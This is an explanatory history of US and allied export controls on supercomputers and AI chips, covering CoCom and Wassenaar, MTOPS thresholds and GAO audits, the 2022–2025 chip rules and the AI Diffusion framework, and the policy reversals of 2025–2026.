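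The second National Academies panel published *Finding Common Ground* in 1991, as the Soviet bloc was breaking up. The panel favoured gradually ending controls on sales that the West could verify were for civilian use, and paying more attention to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An appendix, which did not speak for the main panel, described fixed performance limits for supercomputers as already obsolete.

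In the 1980s India bought a Cray for weather forecasting, under safeguards that kept the country's other scientists from using it. Indian engineers, frustrated by such conditions and by the price of foreign machines, began to build their own. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which combined 64 processors and had a peak of 1.5 billion calculations a second, about nine times that of the Cray-1. They needed only a few years because the United States had restricted finished supercomputers while the American and British processors they used were on open sale. Indian institutes later installed Param machines in Canada, Germany and Russia, among other places.

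### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom closed in March 1994. The bloc it had targeted no longer existed, and CoCom's members disagreed about which countries the controls should target instead. They had no successor ready, so for more than two years each government applied the old lists under its own law. In July 1996, 33 states, including Russia, completed the successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Under CoCom, one member could veto another's sale. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to approve a sale. They report transfers of sensitive goods twice a year and refusals within 60 days. One member may still sell what another has just refused, a practice known as undercutting. The arrangement names no target country. It gained many more members than CoCom had, but only by giving up the veto that had made CoCom effective.

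### A threshold measured in MTOPS

The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales, including those to countries outside the Soviet bloc. At first officials worked from a list of about ten named machines. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers complained that licensing decisions seemed arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (195 MTOPS).

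A computer's MTOPS rating is an estimate of how many calculations it could do each second if all its parts worked at full speed. Officials calculated it from the speed of the processors, the length of the numbers they handled and the connections between them. Where processors shared a memory, the formula counted the most powerful calculating unit in full and each further unit at three-quarters. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, lists a score of 1,283 MTOPS for a computer with one 550-megahertz Pentium III Xeon processor and 8,983 for one with eight. The formula left out software and the computer's speed on actual tasks, so that a licensing officer could work from a data sheet.

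From January 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Western allies could buy any computer without a licence, while countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. About 50 countries in between, including China, Russia, India and Israel, faced one threshold for civilian buyers and a lower one for military buyers. The table gives the official definition of a supercomputer before 1996 and the civilian threshold for this middle group from then on.

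| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | In US regulations from 1992 |
| Late 1993 | 1,500 | Washington wanted 2,000 but Japan objected |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | In force January 1996; 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 for military buyers from early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Same threshold for civilian and military buyers |
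| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | In force March 2002 |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New measure, agreed at Wassenaar in December 2005 |

The measure introduced in 2006 counted trillions of high-precision calculations per second, multiplied by 0.9 for the specialised "vector" processors of traditional supercomputers and by 0.3 for all others. A machine with ordinary processors therefore reached the threshold at 2.5 trillion calculations per second.

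The MTOPS threshold rose almost a thousandfold in about ten years. It went from 7,000 to 190,000 in the two and a half years from July 1999, much faster than processors improved. One reason is that officials began using a larger machine for comparison. The 1999 and 2000 levels roughly matched servers with up to eight processors, while the 2002 level matched a server with 32.

### The Stanford method

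In early 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments asked Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart to work out where the threshold should be. They had about three months. They began with three conditions that must hold for any such control to make sense:

1. Some important military tasks cannot be done properly without a very fast computer.
2. Some hostile countries have the skills to carry out those tasks.
3. Governments can actually control the sale of such computers.

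The third condition sets the lowest sensible threshold. Goodman and colleagues looked for the most powerful computer that governments could no longer control, and checked what Russia, China and India could build for themselves. They considered a computer hard to control if it was small and cheap, if dealers sold it, if thousands were in use, or if its owner could add processors without the maker's help. Their main example was the Silicon Graphics Challenge, a server that met most of these criteria. They assumed such a machine could no longer be controlled about two years after its launch, when a second-hand market had developed. This put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

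Military needs determined the highest sensible threshold. The researchers asked engineers for the smallest computer that would still do a given job usefully. Speed often decided the answer, because a weather forecast is useless if it arrives after the battle. They also had data on about 600 research and testing tasks, many of which needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. The designers of the F-22 fighter, for example, had used a 958-MTOPS Cray. Above the lower limit, one group of tasks needed about 7,000 MTOPS, including developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images. Another group, including military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000. A threshold just below 7,000 would therefore protect almost every task that could still be protected.

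The study also concluded that code-breaking and nuclear weapons design, the main original reasons for restricting supercomputers, could no longer justify the control. The basic versions of both needed less computing power than commercially available machines already offered.

An example shows how quickly such a control loses its basis. Suppose that uncontrollable computers reach 4,000 MTOPS in month 0 and double in performance every 18 months. After t months they reach

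U = 4,000 × 2^(t/18).

They become good enough for a task that needs R MTOPS when

t = 18 × log₂(R/4,000).

| Task (levels loosely based on the study) | Needs (MTOPS) | Month in which uncontrollable computers can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic sensor design | 7,000 | 15 |
| Military weather forecasting | 10,000 | 24 |
| Nuclear blast simulation | 15,000 | 34 |

If these are the only tasks that matter, the control has no basis after month 34. Adding a task that needs twice as much computing power as the most demanding of them would extend that period by only 18 months. Better software shortens the period because the same task then needs a less powerful computer. If software halves each requirement every six years, the control loses its basis in month 27.

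New uses for the fastest computers can restore the basis for export controls, however, and the researchers expected engineers to keep finding such uses. They also said the controls could still fail if the industry stopped making special machines and built its fastest computers from ordinary parts, because no controllable machines would be left. They recommended a review at least once a year.

Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise in 1998 with Patrick Homer. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, published by Stanford's CISAC, they concluded that the controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for fast computers, but it was getting harder to find any that clearly met all three conditions.

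### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO) examined most of the increases in a series of reports under the main title *Export Controls*. In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO objected that the first Stanford study had called some computers uncontrollable without measuring the cost of controlling them. According to the study, tracking might become difficult once anywhere from 200 to several thousand machines were in use. GAO also found that China and similar countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from non-American makers without restrictions.

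The second point does not refute the study, because an American server can reach a restricted buyer through dealers and second-hand sales even if no foreign company makes anything like it. But the study had not measured how often this happened. When GAO asked government agencies for cases in which a hostile country had secretly upgraded an exported computer past the threshold, they had none. The Stanford authors defended their work, and GAO's reply is in the U.S. Senate hearing record, *Senate Hearing 105-871*.

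A more serious gap concerned the second condition. The government had asked the researchers to assess what countries of concern could do with fast computers, but it had too little data for them to do so, and their upper limit reflected American uses instead. The Energy Department did not complete a study of foreign nuclear programmes until June 1998, two and a half years after the threshold rose. It found that fast computers would help China's programme most, particularly under a nuclear test ban, and that a new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal computers.

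Officials also applied the method selectively. The study had found that exports of computers below 4,000 MTOPS could not be controlled, yet the government set the threshold for military buyers at 2,000 and could not tell GAO why. It did not review the thresholds every year either. It left the 1996 levels in place for three and a half years, then announced five increases in the next two and a half.

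GAO's position on clusters, groups of ordinary computers linked to work as one, was not entirely consistent. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective because clusters of uncontrolled computers had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the threshold was 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) then criticised raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, partly on the grounds that clusters were less capable and harder to operate than single machines.

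Both claims can be true, depending on the task. A cluster does well on work that splits into independent pieces but badly where processors must constantly exchange data, as in some kinds of weather prediction. A single MTOPS figure could not capture such differences. Goodman and colleagues made this distinction between tasks in 1995 and left clusters out of their lower limit because of it. They wanted the government to keep a list of important military tasks and remove each one once computers beyond the reach of export controls could do it at a similar cost. But in 2002 Defense Department officials told GAO that they kept no full list of military uses and doubted one would be worth having.

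### The waiting periods imposed by Congress

The higher thresholds of 1996 made exporters responsible for deciding whether a buyer was civilian or military, and some failed to do so properly. A subsidiary of IBM shipped 17 computers to the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 without a licence and was fined $8.5 million in 1998. A computer made by Sun Microsystems was found at a Chinese military research institute and was returned to the United States.

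In November 1997 Congress tightened the rules by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to China, Russia and the other countries in their group. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy Departments had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold only after sending Congress a report and waiting six months. The report had to cover the foreign supply of such computers, all their potential military uses and the effect of those uses on national security.

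Technology soon overtook this procedure. By October 1999, single processors from Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary desktop computer with one of them counted as a high-performance computer. In July, President Clinton had asked to raise the notification level to 6,500. When the six-month wait ended, he announced the next increase, to 12,500, on 1 February 2000. It took effect on 14 August, and 16 days later he notified Congress of another. In October 2000, Congress shortened the wait to 60 days. Under the shorter wait, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) changed the notification rule effective 20 March, just over two months after the announcement.

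The wait could determine whether any sensible threshold existed. In the example above, uncontrollable computers start at 4,000 MTOPS and the least demanding important task needs 7,000. Suppose officials review the threshold every 12 months and each change takes effect after a wait. A threshold set in month 0 has to last until the next one takes effect.

| Wait | Threshold must last until | Uncontrollable computers by then (MTOPS) | Does a threshold below 7,000 stay above them? |
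|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Month 18 | 8,000 | No |
| 2 months | Month 14 | About 6,900 | Yes, barely |

An outdated threshold mainly burdened exporters and licensing officials, since a threshold that is too low does not help a rival. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government cleared 4,092 computers for export under these rules, of which only 141 needed a licence. The 1997 law also required officials to visit every such computer after delivery. China did not allow visits until 1998 and then controlled their timing. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue, some for computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled. Inspectors who did visit could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it.

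Congress had intended the waiting period to give it time to examine a proper justification, but it never received one. The July 1999 report did not assess the effect on national security. The August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses below the new threshold. The December 2001 report named ten companies that would soon sell computers of about 190,000 MTOPS, but GAO found that only Unisys was making them. GAO had also recommended in 1998 that the Defense Department study how countries of concern used fast computers, but four years later the department had not done so.

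### Whether the method made the control last

Raising the threshold kept the controls from covering ordinary computers. By 2004 a typical new desktop scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the original threshold of 195 would have required licences for almost every computer in the world. After the 1996 increase, the number of export licences for computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. In principle, this freed officials to look more closely at the machines that mattered.

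But officials came to use only half of the method. They raised the threshold as uncontrollable computers improved, as the lower limit required, but stopped asking which military tasks the newly released computers could perform. Defense officials told GAO that the threshold of 190,000 MTOPS was based on the market and their view of what they could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that level could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own needs. The government refused very few licences even above the threshold. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China.

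The United States raised its threshold in 2002 without the agreement of the other Wassenaar members, whose threshold was still 28,000. State Department officials warned that this could make it harder to agree on other controls. The United States had usually been the strictest member of CoCom, but now its companies could sell computers that their competitors abroad still needed a licence to export.

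The method assumed that each computer would become uncontrollable about two years after its launch, so it could give the United States only a short lead that had to be constantly renewed. Goodman and colleagues proposed using this lead by having American military engineers work closely with computer makers to get new machines well before their foreign counterparts. GAO wanted the Defense Department to determine what countermeasures the United States would need once rivals had fast computers. The department said this was unnecessary because it was already studying similar issues, but it gave GAO no evidence of those studies.

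By 2001 the controls on computer hardware remained in place more because of the 1997 law than because their method was still useful. In January of that year Clinton said he favoured ending them because no meaningful standard for them remained, but that the law prevented it. GAO, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and a commission at CSIS all recommended abandoning the MTOPS performance measure within a few months of each other. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep the law. The Commerce Department continued to use MTOPS until 2006.

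## The first controls on AI chips, 2022 to January 2025

American officials had kept raising the supercomputer threshold as computers improved. In 2022 the Biden administration instead set a limit on AI chips that it did not intend to raise, so that China would fall further behind. It rewrote the rules several times before leaving office in January 2025, often because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed new products to comply with them narrowly.

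### Sullivan's case for the largest possible lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the new approach on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the old policy as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

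Suppose the best chips double in performance every two years, and each doubling is one generation. Under a sliding scale that keeps a rival two generations behind, the rival can always buy chips with a quarter of the best performance. If the limit instead stays fixed at today's best chip, the rival can buy half the best performance after two years, a quarter after four and a sixteenth after eight. The fixed limit becomes more restrictive without any new decision, as long as the rival cannot make better chips itself.

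Sullivan also drew a lesson from the sanctions on Russia earlier that year. He argued that export controls could not only prevent sales but also impose costs on an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces.

In the speech, Sullivan described what the United States would do in the meantime, pointing to $52 billion for the American chip industry under the CHIPS Act, easier immigration for scientists and closer cooperation with allies. But he did not say how large a lead would be enough or what China could do to have the controls eased, and he proposed no talks with Beijing about limits. He later summed up the policy on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict. That is a way to conduct a rivalry safely, but it sets no end state for the controls.

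### The October 2022 rule

Three weeks after the speech, on 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), they were meant to keep China from using advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons design, and for intelligence work and mass surveillance. The designers also had broader goals. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists three, taken from the work of analyst Greg Allen: to impair Chinese AI by cutting off access to the best chips, to stop China from making such chips, and to stop it from making the machines that produce them.

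The rule fits the broader goals better, because it required officials to presume against most licences for China, whether or not the buyer was military. BIS argued that China deliberately mixes its civilian and military industries, so an exporter often cannot tell what a buyer will do with a chip.

The rule had three main parts. One required a licence to sell China any chip that passed two tests at once:

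- bit length × TOPS of at least 4,800
- interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s)

TOPS are trillions of operations per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. Many chips do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length puts both on the same scale. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TOPS at 16 bits. The interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because developers train a large AI model by spreading the work over thousands of chips, which must constantly share results.

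Nvidia's A100, its best AI chip until 2022, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its interconnect runs at exactly 600 GB/s. BIS appears to have based both limits on this chip. The Stanford researchers of 1995 had worked from the computing needs of particular military tasks, but the 2022 rule did not link its limits to any task.

The second part covered chipmaking. Exporters needed a licence to send certain machines to China, or to send anything under American jurisdiction to a Chinese factory that they knew made advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant roughly the 14- and 16-nanometre generations and newer. The third part required "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) to get a licence before helping such factories, even by servicing a foreign machine that contained nothing American. One commenter later warned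 that engineers might give up their American nationality to keep working in China. BIS replied that it strongly discouraged this but had no authority over immigration.

The controls also covered chips made abroad with American technology. Without this provision, they would not have covered the main target, Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan.

BIS skipped the usual notice period because of what it called an urgent need. But it said it would replace its controls if one of the multilateral export control regimes adopted controls on the same goods. A year later, it said it would submit the items to one such regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia could block them there, so a multilateral replacement was unlikely.

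### Total processing performance and density

Nvidia responded about a month later, in November 2022, with the A800, an A100 with its interconnect slowed to 400 GB/s. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed in 2023. Both could calculate as fast as the originals but met only one of the two criteria for control, so Nvidia could sell them in China without a licence.

BIS revised the rule in October 2023 after learning that chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as those inside, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new version dropped the interconnect test. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls that test easy to get around, since a maker could understate a chip's interconnect speed or sell a chip whose speed the buyer could change later.

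BIS replaced the old score with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS are trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. For most chips the TPP equals the old score, but the definition settled what chipmakers should count as an operation, after companies had complained that this was unclear.

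A limit on TPP alone would have left another way round. A buyer could have bought many smaller chips, each under the limit, and linked them together. BIS therefore added performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres.

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 on a die of 400 square millimetres is under the 4,800 limit, although two of them together would far exceed it. The chip is still controlled because its density is 10 (4,000 divided by 400).

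For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the limits worked as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller must notify BIS first |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller must notify BIS first |
| Other combinations | | No licence under this rule |

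These limits did not apply to chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not meant for data centres. Nvidia's best gaming chip, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300. Within months Nvidia was selling a slightly weaker version, the RTX 4090 D, in China, with a score of about 4,700.

BIS's 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres outside China.

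### How each chip fitted the rules

Nvidia publishes the specifications needed to calculate TPP and performance density for each product. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or half as many multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing that by its die area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 19.4.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
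|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

(CSIS gives the H800's interconnect as 300 GB/s, which would also be under the limit.)

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the first notification band begins. The other notification band starts at a density of 3.2, so a chip with this TPP needs a die larger than 740 square millimetres (2,368 ÷ 3.2) to avoid it. The H20 uses the same die as the H100, with most of the computing capacity removed. BIS no longer limited interconnect speed, so Nvidia could restore it to the full 900 GB/s.

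The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training. Matching the calculating speed of one H100 would take nearly seven H20s, and coordinating more chips adds further difficulty. But the H20 was well suited to inference, which means running a finished model. To produce each piece of text, a chip has to read the model's stored values from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20's memory delivers 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100, so reading a 70-gigabyte model once takes about 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and 21 on the H100. The H20 can therefore answer a single user slightly faster. The H100 regains its advantage when a company serves many users at once, because the chip then does more arithmetic for each reading.

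In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit so that China could use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". BIS acted much more slowly. The A800 had been on the market for about 11 months when BIS issued the rule that stopped it, and Nvidia could still sell the H20 without a licence when the administration left office, more than a year after Raimondo's warning.

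### The Dutch and Japanese measures

The United States could cut off AI chips largely on its own, but not chipmaking machines. ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon are also important suppliers of chipmaking machines. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from selling China its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In early 2023 Washington persuaded both governments to go further.

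Japan added 23 types of equipment to its export control list in July 2023. In September, the Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, starting with the NXT:2000i. These are a generation older than extreme ultraviolet machines, but a factory can print finer patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times. Neither government named China in its rules, and neither restricted the help its own citizens could give, as the United States had.

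The allied measures took effect nine and eleven months after the American ones. BIS had rejected delaying its own rule by even six months because it expected Chinese buyers to use the time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts. The same concern applied to Dutch and Japanese machines, and China's imports of lithography equipment did rise sharply in 2023.

In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over some older ASML machines if they contained any American parts. The Dutch government responded in September 2024 by requiring its own licences for those models, so that ASML would apply in The Hague instead of Washington. American and Dutch controls now covered nearly the same machines, but the United States had achieved this partly by overriding Dutch decisions. CoCom's members had resisted this kind of pressure during the pipeline dispute of 1982.

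### Memory, factories and shell companies

By late 2024 the controls had a clear gap in their coverage of memory chips. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. In 2023 SK Hynix had 53 per cent of the HBM market, Samsung 38 and Micron 9. Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, still relied on Samsung's HBM.

The December 2024 rule restricted HBM by another density measure, bandwidth divided by the area of the stack. Stacks above 2 GB/s per square millimetre needed a licence. A typical HBM2E stack delivers about 460 GB/s from about 110 square millimetres, or roughly 4.2 GB/s per square millimetre, well over the limit. The rule covered stacks sold separately, as a Chinese chipmaker would buy them, but not memory already packaged with a processor such as the H20. China could therefore still import fast memory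 as part of an Nvidia chip.

The same package closed several gaps in the controls on chipmaking. American toolmakers had been able to supply some restricted factories from plants in other countries, as long as no US person took part. BIS extended its authority to such foreign-made machines, but exempted those exported from Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls. It also added 140 entities to its blacklist.

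The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had connected an advanced factory to an older one with an overhead track that carried silicon wafers between them. On paper, the older factory could still buy equipment that the advanced one could not. BIS now told exporters to treat such a physical link as a warning sign.

In January 2025 another rule covered contract factories, which make chips to other companies' designs. Huawei had reportedly used shell companies to get about two million pieces for its AI processors from TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. The new rule required factories to presume that any advanced processor they made was a restricted AI chip, unless a trusted designer had ordered it or a trusted packaging company had confirmed that it had too few transistors to be one. Before the rule, factories could rely much more on what their customers told them.

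### The AI Diffusion framework

BIS published its most ambitious rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in the same week, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) notes. The rule, announced a week before President Biden left office, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. It also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the controls on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could still publish open models of any size.

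The framework treated countries in three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment of large chip orders |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there, once they certified how they would use the chips |
| Middle | Most others, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland | Approval presumed up to 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, then refusal |
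| Third | China, Russia, Iran and others under US arms embargoes | Refusal presumed |

The middle-tier allocation equalled about 50,000 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. A country could get up to twice as much by making security commitments to Washington, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Small orders did not count towards the total, up to a limit of 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* puts this limit at roughly 1,700 chips.

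Data centre companies could exceed the allocation by joining an approval scheme with security standards. A company based in a first-tier country had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company based in a middle-tier country could build the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

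These provisions would have settled several questions the earlier rules had left open. Smugglers had moved chips through third countries, and large orders to nearly every such country would now have needed approval. Chinese companies had also rented restricted chips through the cloud. BIS had asked the industry in 2023 how to control this, and the framework set conditions on cloud companies that helped foreign customers train the largest models. It would also have determined where the next generation of AI data centres could be built, keeping most of the computing power in the United States and allied countries.

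The AI Diffusion Rule was much stronger as a durable framework than anything the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had produced before. It had a stated aim of spreading AI through what BIS called "secure ecosystems" while keeping the most powerful systems among trusted partners. It also had ways to check compliance, including buyers' certifications, reports from approved data centres and a public count of how much of its allocation each country had used.

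The framework's rule for changing its limits was incomplete. The threshold for model weights could rise as open models improved, but the country allocations ran only to 2027 and did not depend on the size of leading AI systems. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that the allocations also did not account for a country's population. Fifty thousand H100s would be about one for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 13 in Luxembourg, both in the middle tier.

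The framework's greatest weakness was that Washington had assigned countries to tiers without their consent. Many governments learned their tier when the rule came out. Poland and Switzerland objected to being in the middle tier. The European Commission objected that only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier, although goods are supposed to move freely among all of them. It argued that the whole Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

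American companies objected too. Nvidia complained that officials had written the rule in secret and that it would weaken American leadership by controlling ordinary technology around the world. Oracle, which builds data centres in many middle-tier countries, predicted that Chinese suppliers would take over much of the market. The Semiconductor Industry Association protested that the government was rushing through a major change days before a new president took office. Microsoft later asked the government to drop the allocations, arguing that countries that could not count on American chips would turn to other suppliers.

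These companies stood to lose sales, but their argument about rival suppliers would still hold if China could export enough good AI chips. In early 2025 Chinese companies could not make enough even for their own market, so the danger was some years away, but a framework meant to last would still have had to deal with it. Anthropic supported the framework and wanted to lower the limit on orders allowed without a licence, to make smuggling harder.

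The framework gave companies 120 days before they had to comply. The Trump administration announced its repeal two days before that period ended.

### Normal upkeep or a missing aim

BIS issued its original controls in October 2022, revised them in October 2023, corrected the revision in spring 2024, and made further large changes in December 2024 and January 2025. Defenders of this record see it as ordinary maintenance. Companies tend to design up to any exact technical limit, and officials cannot foresee every design. BIS issued each of these as an interim rule, already in force but open to comment, so that it could act quickly and fix mistakes afterwards. Under the earlier supercomputer controls, the worst problems had come when officials left the threshold unchanged or had to wait for Congress.

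Critics say the policy keeps reacting to the latest evasion. The CSIS paper on the limits of chip controls calls the restrictions "at best a short-term palliative" for a long-term challenge. Its analysts do not object to withholding the best chips, but argue that only much greater support for chip research and manufacturing can keep the United States ahead. They also doubt the comparison with CoCom. Much of the equipment that CoCom restricted was large and slow to change, and the Soviet Union traded little with the West, whereas AI chips are small, sell in huge numbers and pass through supply chains that include China.

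The defenders have the better case on most of the individual changes. The A800 and H800 defeated the clear purpose of the 2022 rule, and the density measure was a sensible way to prevent the next likely evasion. The changes covering foreign-made tools, linked factories and shell companies also enforced decisions BIS had already made.

The H20 is harder to explain as routine maintenance of the rules. The 2023 rule worked if its aim was to slow China's training of the largest models, because Nvidia had to sell a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's computing power. But if the aim was the largest possible lead in AI, the rule left a serious gap, because the H20 was still very good at running models. The rules mentioned both training and military use of AI but never ranked them, so officials had no agreed test for whether to allow sales of the H20. Starting from specific tasks, as the Stanford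 researchers did, would have forced officials to choose a priority.

Sullivan's formula made such a choice look unnecessary, since any restriction that might widen the lead could count as progress. The administration also described its approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. The two ideas conflict, because a government that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to keep expanding its controls. Within 27 months, the licence requirement for AI chips had grown from one country to the whole world.

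## Reversals, emergency orders and new bans, 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's administration cancelled the worldwide extension of the chip controls in May 2025, and by December it had agreed to let China buy a chip nearly seven times as powerful as one it had banned in April. The government tightened controls again in 2026. The Commerce Department briefly cut off foreign access to two AI models in June, and BIS restricted the remote use of American chips in November. In early December Congress was about to vote on banning sales of the best chips to China for at least 18 months.

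### The repeal of the Diffusion framework

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion framework, to which companies and governments had objected, and would replace it. The next rule of similar scope came 18 months later. The framework had also written some of BIS's earlier guidance into the regulations, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies could not be sure how much of that guidance still applied. BIS did not formally remove most of the framework until 19 November 2026.

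The older national controls stayed in force after the repeal, as they had when CoCom closed, so China still could not buy freely. The repeal mainly affected third countries. The framework had set how many chips they could buy and the terms on which their data centres could serve foreign customers, and for 18 months no rule covered either.

### The H20, the truce and the H200

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The letter's limits on memory and interconnect speed closed the gap left by the 2023 rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

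In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to a trade deal in which China would release rare-earth magnets. He also argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

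The autumn truce followed a second round of escalation. On 29 September Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, adding thousands of subsidiaries. On 9 October Beijing announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and each government suspended its new measure for a year from 10 November. Both kept their older controls, including the American licence rules for AI chips and the Chinese rare-earth licences introduced that April. The two governments later extended the truce.

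In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has faster memory than the H100 but the same processor, so it has the same total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS has used since 2023. Both score 15,824, compared with 2,368 for the H20. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collected its share as an import tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, passed through the United States for testing.

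In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Exporters had to meet security conditions and show that the sales would not leave American customers short of chips. The supply condition came from the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American companies priority access to advanced chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to keep that bill out of the 2025 defence legislation.

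In January 2026 Chinese customs authorities reportedly told their agents to block H200 chips, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Beijing later approved some purchases, with conditions.

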